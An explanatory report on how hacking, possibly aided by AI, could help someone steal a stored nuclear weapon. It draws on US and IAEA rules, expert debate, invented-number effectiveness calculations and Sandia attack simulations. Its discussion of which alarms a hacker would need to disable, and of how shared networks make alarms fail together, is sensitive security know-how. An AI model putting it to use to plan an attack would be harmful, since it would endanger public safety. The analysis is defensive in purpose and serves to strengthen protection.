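# Cyber and AI-enabled threats to the custody and security of nuclear weapons

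## What protects a stored nuclear weapon, and where do computers come in?

Nuclear weapon security is the set of measures that protect nuclear weapons from theft, loss, damage and unauthorised use. The older measures are guards, fences, vaults and strict procedures. Alarms, cameras, door controls and inventory records are also included, and these now run on computers. This has raised a newer worry that a thief might get to a weapon more easily by breaking into the computers or deceiving the people who rely on them. Artificial intelligence (AI) could help with either, but it could also help guards notice an intruder. How much this matters depends on how the protection works, which is best documented for the United States.

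### Who holds the weapons

*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the US military stockpile held about 3,700 warheads in February 2026, with about 1,770 deployed and the rest, slightly more than half, in storage.

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, defines custody as the responsibility for controlling the transfer and movement of a weapon and access to it. The armed forces have custody for most of a weapon's life. They store it, do routine maintenance, and keep custody of it when it goes to a submarine, a missile or a bomber unit. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that builds and maintains nuclear weapons, has custody while it assembles a weapon or takes one apart. NNSA also transports weapons to and from the military.

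The armed forces also move weapons themselves. The Department of Defense's *DoD Transportation of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (2011) requires the government to keep custody throughout these moves and allows no waivers. A commander who is about to lose a weapon must disable it if the weapon is equipped for that. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency, coordinates transfers of custody between the two departments.

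The Departments of Defense and Energy each have their own rules on "surety", the official word for safety, security and control taken together. The Defense Department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) now explicitly covers digital threats. It requires the armed forces to prevent unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon. The Energy Department's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires NNSA to have measures against unauthorised access and theft. The Defense Department defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of something, and the Energy Department acknowledges that nobody can guarantee absolute assurance.

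### Detect, delay, respond

A physical protection system combines sensors, barriers, guards and procedures meant to keep intruders from reaching a stored weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described the system's three tasks in its 2021 guidance for civil nuclear sites, and the same tasks apply to protecting weapons.

Detection starts when a sensor, a guard or a door control picks up something suspicious. It is complete only when someone has investigated the cause and judged it to be a real threat, so an unchecked alarm does not count. Walls, doors, locks and fences provide delay. Any barrier gives way eventually, and its purpose is to use up the intruder's time. According to the IAEA, delay helps the guards only after the first detection. An hour that a thief spends breaking through a wall unnoticed gives them no extra time to respond. Much of the later argument about hacking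 depends on this point. Response is the guards' job, first to interrupt the intruder and then to stop the attack for good. Specialists call detection timely when the alarm comes early enough for guards to arrive before the thief has finished.

The military list is longer: deter, detect, delay, deny, defeat. Here, "deny" means taking away an attacker's advantages, such as surprise and concealment. If denial fails, the forces must do whatever it takes to regain control of the weapon immediately.

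The Department of Energy's *Physical Protection Program* (2021), which governs the department's own sites, including NNSA's, describes how an alarm travels from sensor to operator. When a sensor detects something crossing the outer boundary, it sends a signal to the central alarm station over a line that the system monitors for tampering. Operators there receive alarms, check camera images and call out guards. They hear the alarm and see its type and location on a screen. A secondary alarm station also receives the alarm, because the department wants to prevent a single event from disabling both stations.

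Next the operator looks at the camera view of that stretch of boundary, including video from just before the alarm. The cause will usually be harmless. The department has its sites sort alarms into intrusions, false alarms, nuisance alarms, authorised activity and maintenance, and it tracks how often the harmless kinds occur, since too many make it harder for operators to start a response. If the picture shows an intruder, the operator calls out the guards, directs them and, if necessary, summons help from outside the site. Nearly all the information that travels from the sensor to the guard's radio passes through a computer, but a person still judges what the picture shows.

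### The jobs that computers do

Besides supporting alarm displays and cameras, computers are part of the access control system, which uses badges and readers to control who may pass through a door or gate. At the Energy Department's sites, it requires more proofs of identity as a person gets closer to the most sensitive material, and it records every attempt to pass, successful or not. It can refuse a badge at an inner door if the outer boundary has no record of admitting that badge. It can also require two authorised people to present themselves together before the door opens. Local door controllers keep their own copy of the access list so that they can still operate if the connection to the main computer fails.

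Guards need secure communications with the alarm station and with each other. Inventory records list which weapons and parts should be where, and a false record could in principle hide the loss of one.

Security also depends on the files kept on people. Both departments run personnel reliability programmes for anyone who handles nuclear weapons or is allowed to approach them unescorted. Before certifying someone, officials carry out a security investigation and a medical evaluation, review the person's records and qualifications, and hold an interview. They repeat the evaluation periodically. A badge reader only checks a list, so it will admit the wrong person if the list is wrong.

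Some of these computers hold information on office networks. Others, called operational technology, monitor or control physical equipment such as sensors, locks and cameras. The Department of Defense explicitly names operational technology in its definition of "digital means". An intrusion into an office network may expose secrets, while an intrusion into operational technology could change what a door or an alarm does.

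The IAEA similarly distinguishes four possible aims of a cyberattack on a protection system: to read sensitive information, to falsify it, to put a system out of service, or to make a system do something it should not, such as unlock a door. When a cyberattack prepares the way for a physical attack, the agency calls the combination a blended attack, and it warns that the cyberattack may come long before the physical one. It therefore advises sites that discover a compromise to consider whether someone meant it to help a later break-in.

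An obvious defence is to keep the protection system off the internet. A network has an air gap if it is separated from the internet and from other networks. The Department of Energy lets its sites put the alarm system either on a stand-alone network, which has an air gap in the plain sense, or on a segregated part of a shared network, which does not. On a shared network, switches and software keep the alarm system apart from business traffic.

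Even an air gap may protect less than it seems to. In *Investigation of Cyber-Enabled Physical Attack Scenarios*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, Clem (2015) wrote that "isolation is a myth" and cited Stuxnet, malicious software that reached its target without an internet connection. "Myth" is too strong, since an air gap does shut out an attacker who can work only from a distance. But it does not keep out the people needed to repair, update and run the isolated network.

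### Insiders, and the attackers a site must plan for

An insider is a person with authorised access who helps an attacker, knowingly or not. This includes both a guard who takes a bribe and a colleague who mentions a detail of the alarm system to a friendly stranger.

The main procedural safeguard is the two-person rule, which requires that nobody be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. The Department of Defense requires both people to be certified under a reliability programme, and each must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. The department also bars people from serving on a team that can reach a weapon if they have access to the Energy Department's secrets about how someone might cause an unauthorised detonation.

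At its most sensitive sites, the Department of Energy also applies the two-person rule to the protection equipment. A technician who opens an alarm, camera or door-control component needs a second person present, or an escort who would recognise malicious tampering. The department restricts who may change the alarm software and requires the system to log what was changed, when and by whom. An alarm station operator needs authorisation to switch off a detection point and cannot do so without the other station's operator knowing. These rules make sabotage by an insider harder, but two insiders acting together, or one deceived by an attacker, remain a problem.

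The Energy Department's planners must build their protection around the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. In *Identifying and Defeating Blended Cyber-Physical Security Threats*, a 2007 Sandia paper, Wyss, Sholander and colleagues write that such a description should cover the attackers' numbers, expertise, equipment and money, how long they would spend planning, and whether they are willing to die.

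The description relies on judgment because security against a creative adversary is hard to quantify. At Congress's direction, NNSA asked the National Academies whether it could use more quantitative methods to manage security. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons* (2011) largely concluded that it could not. The committee found no comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies such an adversary might use, or for assigning probabilities to them. It saw more to gain from studying how security measures depend on one another, which it considered one of the weak points of NNSA's approach at the time. Computers make that advice more pressing because alarms, cameras and doors that once failed separately may now share a network and could fail together.

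### What a successful hack leaves undone

Even if a hacker gained control of some alarms or doors, a thief would still have to get past every barrier and patrol that does not depend on the hacked computers. The thief would then have to open whatever holds the weapon. The Energy Department's vaults for nuclear material are built to slow forced entry with walls and doors that no software controls. The thief would also have to move the weapon off the site and escape with it while the government tried to recover it. NNSA maintains plans and procedures for such a recovery.

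Wyss and colleagues calculate a blended attack's chance of success by multiplying the chance that the hack works by the chance that the physical attack succeeds once the hack has worked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hack has a 50% chance of disabling the alarms, and that disabling them would raise a thief's chance of success from 2% to 10%. The blended attack would then have a 5% chance of success, more than twice that of the physical attack alone. If the hack had only a 10% chance of working, the blended attack's chance would fall to 1%, and the thief would do better without the hack. Wyss and colleagues likewise found that good computer security could make a purely physical attack the more attractive choice at the example facilities they examined. Real numbers are hard to find, and they acknowledged that methods for estimating the success of a cyberattack were less developed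 than those for physical security.

Use-control devices, such as locks that prevent arming without the right code, also make it harder for someone who has stolen a weapon to cause a nuclear detonation, though not every weapon has every device.

Stealing a weapon also differs from hacking a launch order. According to the Department of Defense, crews of US missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers need a code from outside before they can use their weapons. Someone who forged a launch order would attack the communications between the president and the crews, without needing to go near a weapon. A thief has no use for a launch order and has to get past the alarms, doors and guards around a particular weapon.

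### What secrecy does to the evidence

Nuclear-armed states keep most details of this protection secret, since a full description would be most useful to a thief. The United States now makes less of this information public than it once did. The Department of Defense's *Security Policy for Protecting Nuclear Weapons* (1988) is publicly available. For the 2015 version, the official website offers only a one-page notice that the document is controlled, with a telephone number for authorised users. The accompanying detailed security manual is classified.

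The public record is therefore most limited for military storage, where most of the weapons are. The alarm system described above comes from the Energy Department's rules for its own sites, and military storage may follow stricter or different rules. A published rule also doesn't prove that a site follows it, and testing can't easily fill these gaps. Clem expected that operators would not allow security testing on protection systems in use, found few public case studies of attacks that combined hacking with physical entry, and noted that a discovered weakness could be anything from unclassified to highly classified. Researchers who want to publish have to rely on laboratory set-ups and civil equipment, which may not resemble the systems that guard weapons.

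The IAEA cautions that the absence of attacks on a protection system does not prove that the system deters anyone. Likewise, an absence of reported computer break-ins may mean that the defences held, that nobody tried, or that the report is classified. Public information can also make weapons seem less secure than they are, because a weakness in one system may be known while the backup that would have caught the thief is secret.

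## Who thinks a cyber-assisted theft is plausible, and who doubts it?

Little evidence is public, so people who write about cyber-assisted theft argue mostly from comparable events and general knowledge of nuclear security. The clearest statement that it could happen comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction. In 2016 NTI convened former officials, retired commanders and academic experts to study how cyberattacks might affect US nuclear weapons. Former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz, former US senator Sam Nunn and former British defence secretary Des Browne co-chaired the group.

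*Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018) describes the four scenarios that the group analysed, the fourth of which is a theft. In the first three, attackers fake a warning of incoming missiles, cut communications during a crisis, or hide malicious code in a weapon's components.

### The missing weapon

The theft takes place in a European country that hosts US nuclear weapons, during major political unrest. The base's security systems go down, and the commanders temporarily lose control of the buildings that house the weapons. Weeks later, they find at least one weapon is missing.

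Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer don't explain how the thieves in this scenario get past the guards, open whatever holds the weapon and leave the base with it, or why the loss takes weeks to discover. They call all four scenarios plausible but give no probabilities, and they expect the likelihood to vary with the attacker and over time. They are less emphatic about theft than about false warnings. They answer "Absolutely" to the question of whether a false warning could happen, while they write that the theft scenario "should be of concern". They consider theft more credible than a forged order to launch.

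Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer give two reasons for concern. The first is that the security of US weapons stationed abroad has come into doubt before. They cite the attempted military coup in Turkey in 2016, when the United States stored nuclear weapons at Incirlik Air Base. During the coup attempt, the base lost power, US Air Force planes could not fly, and the authorities detained the Turkish base commander on suspicion of taking part. The second reason is that attackers elsewhere have used cyber means to defeat access controls. They refer to "established instances" of this but do not name one.

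Incirlik is good evidence for the political half of the scenario because it shows that a host country's troubles can reach a base with nuclear weapons very quickly, and that a power cut and a leadership crisis can happen at the same time. It is no evidence for the cyber half, since Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer do not report that anyone hacked the base's security systems or tried to reach a weapon. They also acknowledge that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on nuclear weapons systems as of 2018.

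Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer rely heavily on a general argument about computers. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical information technology would work under attack from a sophisticated, well-resourced opponent. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer infer that the government should operate as if any system with digital components, including nuclear weapons systems, may already be compromised. On its project page, *Addressing cyber nuclear security threats*, NTI says that nuclear security grew up around "guns, guards, and gates" and has not caught up with the cyber threat. Assuming the worst is sensible for someone defending a base, but it doesn't establish how likely it is that a thief could switch off the alarms and take advantage while they were off.

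Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend that the United States and other nuclear-armed states regularly review how cyber threats could worsen the existing physical threats to their weapons, both now and as their adversaries become more capable. They are most worried about the US weapons in Europe, which they call "uniquely vulnerable" to a blended attack for as long as they stay there. Even a sceptic could support such a review, because the first step would be to assess how serious the danger is.

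### What other specialists mean by theft

Most writing on cyber threats to nuclear weapons deals with launch, false warning and deterrence, and when it mentions theft, it usually means theft of secrets. In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, Unal and Lewis (2018) warn that hackers could steal weapon designs and sell them, possibly to non-state groups. They list thirteen areas of nuclear weapons systems that might be vulnerable to cyberattack, most of which involve communications, targeting or sensor data. The list includes transport, laboratories and assembly facilities, but not the alarms and door controls of storage sites.

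Even so, some of the secrets they have in mind would help someone planning to steal a weapon. Unal and Lewis note that a hack can reveal a facility's layout and personal details of its staff. The layout would help a thief plan a route, and the personal details could help them find an employee to bribe, threaten or deceive.

Andrew Futter, a British scholar of nuclear strategy, also puts espionage first. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2016), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, he calls it by far the biggest challenge of the cyber age for nuclear weapons. He sorts the more aggressive attacks into two kinds: disabling attacks, which stop weapons or their command systems from working, and enabling attacks, which help to bring about a launch or an explosion. Stealing a weapon from its vault fits neither description. Futter expects attackers to use hacking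 as a "force multiplier" alongside other military means, which is the idea behind a blended attack, but he is thinking mainly of conflict between states.

He also says that intrusions with different aims often look the same, and that espionage can turn into sabotage without warning. This makes it harder for a site to follow the IAEA's advice to judge whether an intruder was preparing a later break-in.

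Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy at Stanford University, has written a book on the subject and summarised his views in a set of slides, *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin 2021). In the slides he covers deliberate cyber risks from the design of weapons to their use, including corrupted simulation codes that give false confidence in the stockpile, attacks on missiles and bombers, failures of early warning, and a president cut off from the forces, but not the theft of a weapon. In a 2021 article, *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, he warns that nearly every part of managing the nuclear force depends on information technology, "from stockpile management to launch", and may be far more vulnerable than policymakers realise. This warning is broad enough to include the computers relevant to a theft, but the dangers he names are disruption, destruction and corruption.

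Futter and Lin both belonged to NTI's study group, so they are not independent support for its conclusions, though membership did not commit them to every part of the report. They give theft little attention in their own work, which means that specialists have scrutinized the theft scenario far less than false alarms or forged orders. This doesn't mean that they reject the scenario, since their main subject is the command of nuclear forces.

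### The case for doubt

The simplest objection to cyber-assisted theft, whether of weapons or of nuclear material, is that a cyberattack can't physically remove anything. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Dangers*, a policy brief for two organisations that promote nuclear disarmament, Boulanin and Ogilvie-White (2014) consider an IAEA scenario in which a cyberattack on a civil nuclear facility leads to the theft of nuclear material. They call it feasible but very challenging, because someone would still have to enter the facility and take the material, most likely by attacking the guards. The difficulty would depend on the site's security and on whether any employees were helping.

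Boulanin and Ogilvie-White take one form of cyber-assisted theft of nuclear weapons fairly seriously. Hackers might look for the locations and transport schedules of warheads carried on mobile systems, in order to steal them. They consider this more feasible than paralysing a state's command system or issuing false orders, because more officials need the information and so more computers hold it. But the hack would be only one step in a plan that defenders could stop at many stages. NTI and these sceptics disagree more about how hacking could contribute to a theft than about whether it could. In NTI's scenario, hacking disables the security systems around the weapon, while in the policy brief it helps the thieves find the weapon but leaves all the guards in place.

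Matt Caylor, a US Navy officer, is a more thorough sceptic. *The Cyber Threat to Nuclear Deterrence* (Caylor, 2016), written for the website War on the Rocks, mainly argues that cyber threats have not made nuclear deterrence obsolete. It objects to comparing nuclear weapons with a well-defended company network, because hackers can expect to reach a company's network through the internet, whereas American nuclear weapons "are not online". Even an attacker with physical access would face unfamiliar, purpose-built control systems. People also check one another's work when they inspect and load weapons. Areas that hold nuclear material have communications with no outside link and several layers of physical security, so if one system failed, the others would still be in place.

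Caylor also estimates that a cyberattack as sophisticated as Stuxnet against nuclear weapons would take billions of dollars in state funding, putting it beyond terrorists and criminals. Boulanin and Ogilvie-White doubt that terrorists could carry out a complex cyberattack involving nuclear weapons, even with state funding. Applied to theft, this is probably the doubters' best argument: the groups with the strongest reason to steal a weapon lack the skill to hack its protection, and most states with the skill already have nuclear weapons.

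However, both estimates are for attacks on the weapons or their command systems. A thief might only need to disable some cameras or open a door at one site for long enough to get in and out. That could take much less effort, though neither work estimates how much. Both also appeared before AI could do much of a hacker's work.

The age of nuclear systems also gives the doubters some support. Futter quotes General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in 2013 that much of the command system was old and hard-wired, which makes it very difficult to attack from outside. American University's *Book Review* of Lin's book describes the old command system as relatively invulnerable to cyberattack and reports that Lin wants the military to run it alongside its replacement for a time. This is more reassuring about launch orders than about theft, because the alarms and cameras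 at a storage site may not be as old as the command system.

Caylor considers espionage the most probable cyber threat to a nuclear stockpile and allows that it might reveal where weapons are stored. He sees no harm to deterrence in this, since an enemy who knows where the weapons are still has to fear them. But it could help a thief, who has to locate a weapon before stealing it. Caylor also relies on strong physical security, but Borja and Ramana, writing in 2019 about US land-based missiles, caution that the careful physical protection they accept the United States provides does not show equal care over computers.

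### What officials and analysts have written since 2025

More recent statements mostly concern dangers other than theft. In April 2026, NNSA (2026) published a summary of its *Comprehensive Cyber Assurance Strategy*, which covers operational technology and the information technology connected with the weapons themselves. The strategy is part of the agency's work against subversion, meaning efforts to tamper with weapons or with the facilities that produce and maintain them. Preventing theft is not its stated purpose, but its measures might also hinder a thief who relied on hacking.

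After hackers attacked NNSA in July 2025, The Strategist's *Chinese cyberattack on US nuclear agency highlights importance of cyber hygiene* (2025) pointed out that nuclear facilities rely heavily on digital systems and warned of consequences such as radiation leaks. This supports NTI's general point that computers matter to nuclear safety and security, but it isn't evidence for or against the likelihood of a weapon being stolen. The public argument about theft still rests mainly on writing from 2014 to 2018.

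### The facts in dispute

Both sides accept that a theft would require people who are physically present. They disagree about how much protection comes from isolating computers from outside networks. Caylor treats this isolation as a major reason for confidence, while Unal and Lewis advise states to stop relying on such "air gaps". They cite Stuxnet and experiments in which researchers extracted data from isolated computers. The experiments are weaker evidence, because extracting data does not show that an attacker could control an alarm. Stuxnet did damage physical equipment, but Futter notes that its makers first had to put considerable effort into studying the target, and that an unwitting employee probably carried it in.

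Lin reports a similar pattern in Pentagon tests of weapon systems in general, where security measures kept out remote users but not insiders or people nearby. The protection a storage site gets from isolation would then depend on how well it controls its technicians and suppliers, and on whether anyone checks the equipment they bring in.

The two sides also make different assumptions about guards. In NTI's scenario, people fail to make up for the loss of the security systems, whereas Caylor expects people to be the safeguard that a cyberattack cannot reach. Whether guards could compensate would depend largely on how the systems failed. If every screen in the central alarm station went dark, the guards would know something was wrong and could go to the weapons in person, but they might have no reason to go if the screens kept showing that all was normal. Even guards who noticed an attack might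 not respond. Lin mentions that defenders in the Pentagon's tests sometimes detected the testers and did nothing, though those defenders were protecting many kinds of weapon systems, and guards at a nuclear storage site may be more alert.

Finally, the two sides disagree about whether one group could combine the necessary skills. The doubters assume that terrorists and criminals could not get a capable hacking team. Unal and Lewis see criminals and hackers working together more closely, and cite drug smugglers who worked with hackers to get into the container system at the port of Antwerp. The smugglers did not have to become hackers themselves, which weakens the claim that only a state could combine the two skills. But a commercial port is a much easier target than a vault with armed guards. To steal a weapon, the hackers would have to understand the particular site's systems, and an armed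 team would have to be in position while the hack was still working. Neither NTI nor its critics name a group that has done both.

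## How much would disabled alarms help a thief?

Disabling the alarms would help a team of hackers and gunmen only as much as those alarms had been contributing to protection. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a text for an international training course, describes a standard method engineers use to estimate that contribution in cases of theft and sabotage at nuclear facilities.

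### The standard calculation

The method gives a protection system a score from 0 to 1, called system effectiveness, which is the product of two probabilities. The probability of interruption is the chance that enough guards arrive in time to make the intruders stop and deal with them. The probability of neutralization is the chance that the guards, once there, capture or kill the intruders or make them flee. Alarms mainly affect the probability of interruption.

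To estimate how much disabled alarms would help a thief, an analyst chooses a path to the target and lists the steps intruders must take, how long each takes, and how likely the site is to detect them at each one. An alarm counts as detection only once someone has judged it to be real, so in draft guidance from 2022 the IAEA multiplies the probability of sensing an intruder by the probability of assessing the alarm correctly. If a sensor picks up 95% of intruders and the operator recognises 80% of those alarms as real, the probability of detection is 76%. A hacker could therefore lower that probability by misleading the operator, even if the sensor still worked perfectly.

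The analyst then works backwards from the target, adding up the time the intruders still need, until the total exceeds the time the guards need to respond. The critical detection point is the last detection point at which an alarm still gives the guards enough time to arrive. Alarms up to and including that point are timely, but a later alarm, however reliable, does not raise the probability of interruption.

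The guards' response time includes the time it takes to pass on the alarm, check it and send them out. A hack that only slowed down the checking could therefore make the guards too late to stop the thief, even if the alarm worked. The probability of interruption can fall abruptly with a small delay. In one of the course's teaching examples, it is 0.6 if the guards need four, five or six minutes, and zero if they need seven.

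Most sites have many paths an intruder could take, and Sandia National Laboratories rates the whole system by the weakest one, assuming intruders will find it. A hack can turn a well-protected path into the weakest, so the analyst has to recalculate all of them.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a thief has to pass three alarms to reach a weapon, and the alarms detect intruders with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The third alarm is too late to help, because a thief who reaches it needs only four more minutes to finish and the guards need five to arrive. To avoid timely detection, the thief has to get past the first two alarms undetected. If those alarms work independently, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the probability of timely detection is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

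Suppose a hacker interferes with the first alarm so that it detects the thief only one time in ten. The probability of timely detection falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82. The thief's chance of getting past both alarms rises ninefold, from 2% to 18%, but most attempts would still fail. If the hacker also reduces the second alarm's detection probability to 0.1, the probability of timely detection drops to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, and most attempts would get past both alarms.

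The guards can make up most of this loss by responding faster, even if neither alarm is repaired. If they arrive in three minutes instead of five, the third alarm, which the hacker has not touched, becomes timely. The probability of timely detection is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.92. A barrier that delayed the thief by another two minutes after the third alarm would have the same effect.

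The table adds the guards' chance of winning, which is set at 0.9 throughout.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Timely detection | System effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Both early alarms work | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Hacker cuts the first alarm to 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Hacker cuts both early alarms to 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Both cut, but the guards arrive in three minutes | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Keeping the guards' chance of winning at 0.9 is optimistic. Guards without working cameras may not know how many intruders there are or where they have gone, so they could fight less well.

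The example also covers only the route to the weapon, while a thief has to get out again. According to Sandia National Laboratories, an analysis of theft can cover both the way in and the way out, or it can aim more cautiously to stop the thief before the target is removed, in which case only the way in matters. Getting out takes more time and may lead the thief past more alarms, so if the way out counts, some alarms that come too late to prevent sabotage could still come early enough to prevent theft.

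### When alarms fail together

Multiplying the chances of getting past each alarm gives the chance of getting past them all only if the alarms are independent, meaning that one alarm's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Alarms on a shared network may not be independent. Reliability engineers have long dealt with this problem in other equipment. *Reliability Analysis for Physically Separated Redundant System* discusses common-cause failures, in which a single event such as a fire or flood disables both a component and its backup, and recommends keeping the two physically apart.

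A hacker can also be a common cause of failure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hacker gains control of a network that both early alarms share and cuts each alarm's detection probability to 0.1. The thief's chance of getting past both is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.81, or about 10%, which is five times the original 2%. An analyst who allowed for the hacker but treated the alarms as independent would use their average detection probabilities, 0.82 and 0.73, and put the thief's chance at 0.18 × 0.27, or only about 5%.

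*Addressing the dependency problem in access security system architecture design* (1996) analyzed how dependence between two security devices changes the system's rates of false alarms and missed intruders, and identified some kinds of dependence as desirable. But dependence has little benefit when the same cause can silence both alarms.

The Sandia course calculates the probabilities of interruption and neutralization separately and then multiplies them. Its slides call this method "now-discredited", and the course uses it only because a proper analysis would take too long to teach. In US practice, analysts turn a path into a detailed scenario and simulate the whole attack, because how the guards learn of the intruders also affects how the fight goes. Including computers makes the analysis harder still. Gordon and Wyss (2005), also at Sandia, compared methods for combining its cyber and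 physical parts two years before the course. The simple formula helps show why backup alarms matter, but it isn't a reliable measure of how safe a particular site is.

### The risk of preparing a hack

A hack may also alert the site to the thief before the physical attack begins. Snell and Rivers, in *The Treatment of Blended Attacks in Nuclear Security Effectiveness Assessments* (2015), suggest treating the hacker as another insider. If a dishonest technician and a hacker can each disable the same equipment, the effect on the site's protection is much the same, so the site can reuse its existing insider analysis. This approach also helps the site find its critical elements, the components whose loss would push the system's effectiveness below an acceptable level.

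Their formula for total effectiveness is 1 − (1 − *D*)(1 − *E*), where *D* is the chance that defenders detect the attackers during their long, quiet preparation, and *E* is the effectiveness of the protection during the open attack, assuming the preparation worked. In the invented example, disabling both early alarms reduces *E* from 0.88 to 0.17 and raises the thief's chance of success from 12% to 83%. If the defenders have a 50% chance of detecting the preparation, the thief's overall chance is about 41%. The defenders would have to detect the preparation about 86% of the time to cancel the advantage the thief gains from the hack.

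The formula counts every detected hack as a success for the defenders, although in practice someone has to understand what it means and act on it. Snell and Rivers also acknowledge that the combined computer and physical systems are too complex for their method to evaluate thoroughly. Some of the times involved are indefinite, such as a wait for the next shipment, so the result may be a range instead of a single number.

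### Sandia's simulated attacks

In *Defensive Cybersecurity Architecture Design Using Force-on-Force Cyber-Physical Modeling*, Maccarone, Hahn and colleagues (2025) simulated a complete attack instead of using the simple formula. They used combat software in which individual guards and attackers move, see, hear and shoot. An armed team tried to sabotage a fictional small nuclear reactor while hackers interfered with the site's detection systems. Exercises with real people are expensive, and the researchers estimated that properly testing even a small number of systems would take hundreds of exercises.

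They considered four detection systems, each either working or compromised, which gives 16 combinations. They ran the attack 600 times for each combination, 9,600 times in total, and counted how often the defenders won.

The defenders won 97.8% of the runs with everything working and 16.2% with all four systems compromised. Losing any single system made little difference, and the defenders still won 97.2% to 99.5% of the time. Losing two systems also made little difference for five of the six possible pairs, but the sixth pair cut the win rate to about 65%. When three systems were compromised, the win rate ranged from about 17% to nearly 100%, depending on which one was left.

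The harmful pair shows that testing systems one at a time can be misleading. With everything working, the defenders' odds of winning were about 45 to 1. According to the statistical model that Maccarone and colleagues fitted to the results, losing one system of the pair multiplied those odds by 0.93, and losing the other multiplied them by 0.76. Multiplied together, these effects would have left the odds at about 32 to 1, or a win rate of 97%, but losing both systems cut the odds to less than 2 to 1. Each system had been compensating for the loss of the other, so neither seemed important when only one was disabled.

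Surprisingly, the defenders did slightly better after losing one of the systems than with all four working, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that this system's alarms made the simulated guards rush towards the attackers and expose themselves. They recommended re-examining the guards' tactics, since an early alarm is of limited use if the guards respond to it poorly.

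The fall from 97.8% to 16.2% is much too large to be chance, but it comes from one invented site, and Maccarone and colleagues warn against drawing direct design recommendations from it. They assumed that the hack had already worked, so the figures don't measure how likely that is. The attackers wanted to sabotage the reactor, whereas thieves would also have had to get back out, which would probably have given the guards more time. But the guards' radios always worked, and a hacker who could also disrupt communications might have done more damage.

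The simulated defenders also never realised they had been hacked. The researchers had too little evidence to model how guards would react to knowing this, which they thought could make guards either more alert or more hesitant. When a guard reported seeing intruders, the simulated commander sent others to investigate, but ordered a full defence only when certain sensors confirmed the threat. With those sensors compromised, what the guards saw and heard had less effect on the response than it might at a real site.

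Another exercise was more reassuring, because the defenders defeated all four attacks even though hacking took away much of their early warning. *Cyber-Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities* (Evans, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists from Sandia and Idaho National Laboratory played out the attacks on another invented reactor, with separate teams for the attackers and defenders. The defenders usually discovered the attack when the fighting began, and would have spotted the attackers significantly sooner without the hacks. But the hackers could not disable the lighting or the physical barriers, or stop the guards from seeing the site for themselves.

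Four games are far too few to estimate a win rate, and Evans and colleagues call their evaluation inconclusive. They thought some of the attacks could have succeeded against tired, understaffed or disorganised guards. Still, the people playing the guards did better than the simulated guards had done with all four systems compromised, perhaps partly because they were free to act on what they saw.

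One compromised component can also do more harm than the simulation's results for single systems might suggest. *Effectiveness evaluation of a nuclear facility security system* (2023) applied the traditional calculation to a model facility where hackers attacked one critical digital part of the protection system, and found a significant drop in effectiveness. Both results can be right, because the harm depends on what else can do the lost component's job.

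### Keeping backup systems apart

It should be hard for a hacker to disable a system and its backup together. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Series No. 17-T (Rev. 1)* (2021) describes how civil nuclear facilities can achieve this with security levels and security zones.

A security level is the degree of protection a job needs. The agency's example has five levels, with the strictest requirements at level 1 and the loosest at level 5. The operator lists the jobs that must be done at the site, decides how bad the consequences would be if someone interfered with each, and assigns levels accordingly. A system takes the level of the job it performs. Few systems should be at level 1, and they should be simple and have as little contact with other systems as possible. An office system at level 5 can do many jobs and connect much more freely.

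Grading also saves a lot of work. Snell and Rivers report that when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civil reactors, began its cyber inspections, it found as many as 2,500 critical digital devices at a single site. Its original approach called for assessing 148 security controls on each device, or 370,000 assessments at a site that size. Snell and Rivers recommend concentrating on the devices whose failure would do the most harm.

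A security zone is a group of computers that trust one another and are walled off from other groups. All systems in a zone have the same security level, set by whichever of their jobs needs the most protection. Locked cabinets and blocked ports protect the zone's physical boundary, while firewalls or devices that pass data in only one direction control what crosses its electronic boundary. A hacker who gets into one zone has to break through another boundary to reach the next. An outside attacker would normally have to get through several, and monitoring in the less protected zones may catch the intrusion before it reaches anything critical.

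Two systems can need the same level but belong in different zones. The IAEA gives the example of redundant systems, which do the same job so that one can take over if the other fails. If they shared a zone, a single intrusion could disable both. Maccarone and colleagues gave the two more important detection systems at their hypothetical reactor a higher level and put them in separate zones, because losing both had done much more harm than losing either one. The other two could share a zone at a lower level, since losing them together had not hurt the defenders.

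In the invented example, the thief had about a 10% chance of getting past both early alarms when they shared a network that a hacker had a 10% chance of controlling. If each alarm has its own zone, and a hacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each, the chance of controlling both is 1%. The thief's chance of getting past both alarms falls to about 5%, even though neither alarm is harder to hack.

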